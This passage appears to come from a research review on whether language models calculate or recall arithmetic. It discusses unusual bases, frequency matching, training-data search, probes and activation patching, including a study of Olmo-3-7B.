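Unusual bases change the right answer while keeping the digits familiar. In base 8, 17 + 25 is 44, because the numbers stand for 15 and 21 and their sum, 36, is written 44. A model that relies on the familiar sum would output 42. A correct answer doesn't rule out recall, though, because the model might convert the numbers to base 10, use a memorised sum and convert the result back. If the model fails, it may be because the conversion is difficult.

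Both unusual bases and redefined operators would work well with probes, because the familiar answer and the correct one are different numbers. A researcher could probe each layer to see whether the familiar answer, 42, appears before the correct one, 44, and test whether patching away the 42 helps the model. No one appears to have done this with large pretrained models yet. Levy and Geva used several bases, but only for the probe's labels, and the numbers in their prompts were in base 10.

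Frequency matching tests for recall more directly. We could compare two sums whose operands are equally common in the training text, but only one of which appears there as a complete equation. If the model is equally accurate on both, and patching gives similar maps, recall of the equation is unlikely to matter. Niu and colleagues combined token frequency with an analysis of the residual stream, but their tasks were not arithmetic. No one seems to have combined frequency matching with probes or patching for sums yet.

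Checking whether a problem appeared in training requires data that researchers can search. Search tools now work at large scale, and *Formula-One Prompting* (2026) used one to count phrases in eight text collections totaling about 81.7 trillion tokens. However, a search for "17 + 25 = 42" misses "seventeen plus twenty-five", or the same sum in a table or on a shopping receipt. Finding no match therefore doesn't prove that the problem was absent from the training data.

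Experimenters can also control the training data, as with the small models trained on known problems. *Nothing from Something* (2026) does this with a language model by removing text with numbers from its pre-training data before teaching it arithmetic. The removal made the model far worse at predicting arithmetic problems before that teaching began, which suggests that little arithmetic remained in the data. But a model pre-trained without numbers may learn arithmetic differently from one trained on them throughout.

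*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) comes closest to combining a data search with both probes and patching. Dalton studied Olmo-3-7B, whose developers have published the data from the later training stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Dalton searched this data for the additions used in the experiments and found few exact matches for the four-digit and six-digit sums.

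Linear probes could read the carries in this model. Dalton then chose pairs of problems that differed in the carry into one column and tried to transfer the carry just before the model worked on that column in its written steps. In 64 pairs, replacing the states of eight tokens at layer 27 never produced the complete answer that the new carry should have given. A method that learns which part of the state to exchange succeeded in 12.5% of pairs in the final version of the model. The failed patches don't show whether the model used the carries. The data search counts somewhat against recall of whole four-digit and six-digit sums, but it left out the pre-training data, where most exposure to arithmetic would occur. The model also wrote out its steps instead of answering directly.

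GPT-J and Pythia would allow a more complete test, because researchers have already mapped their arithmetic by patching and can search their training data, the Pile. Stolfo and colleagues' same-result control could be run separately on sums that appear in the Pile and on sums with equally common operands that don't. If the late MLPs behave the same way for both groups, recall of complete sums can't explain the patching results. But both models are poor at arithmetic with larger numbers, where most of the missing sums would be, so researchers would again have to rely on the problems the models happen to solve. Newer open models calculate better, but their training data is larger, so fewer sums are certain to be absent from it.
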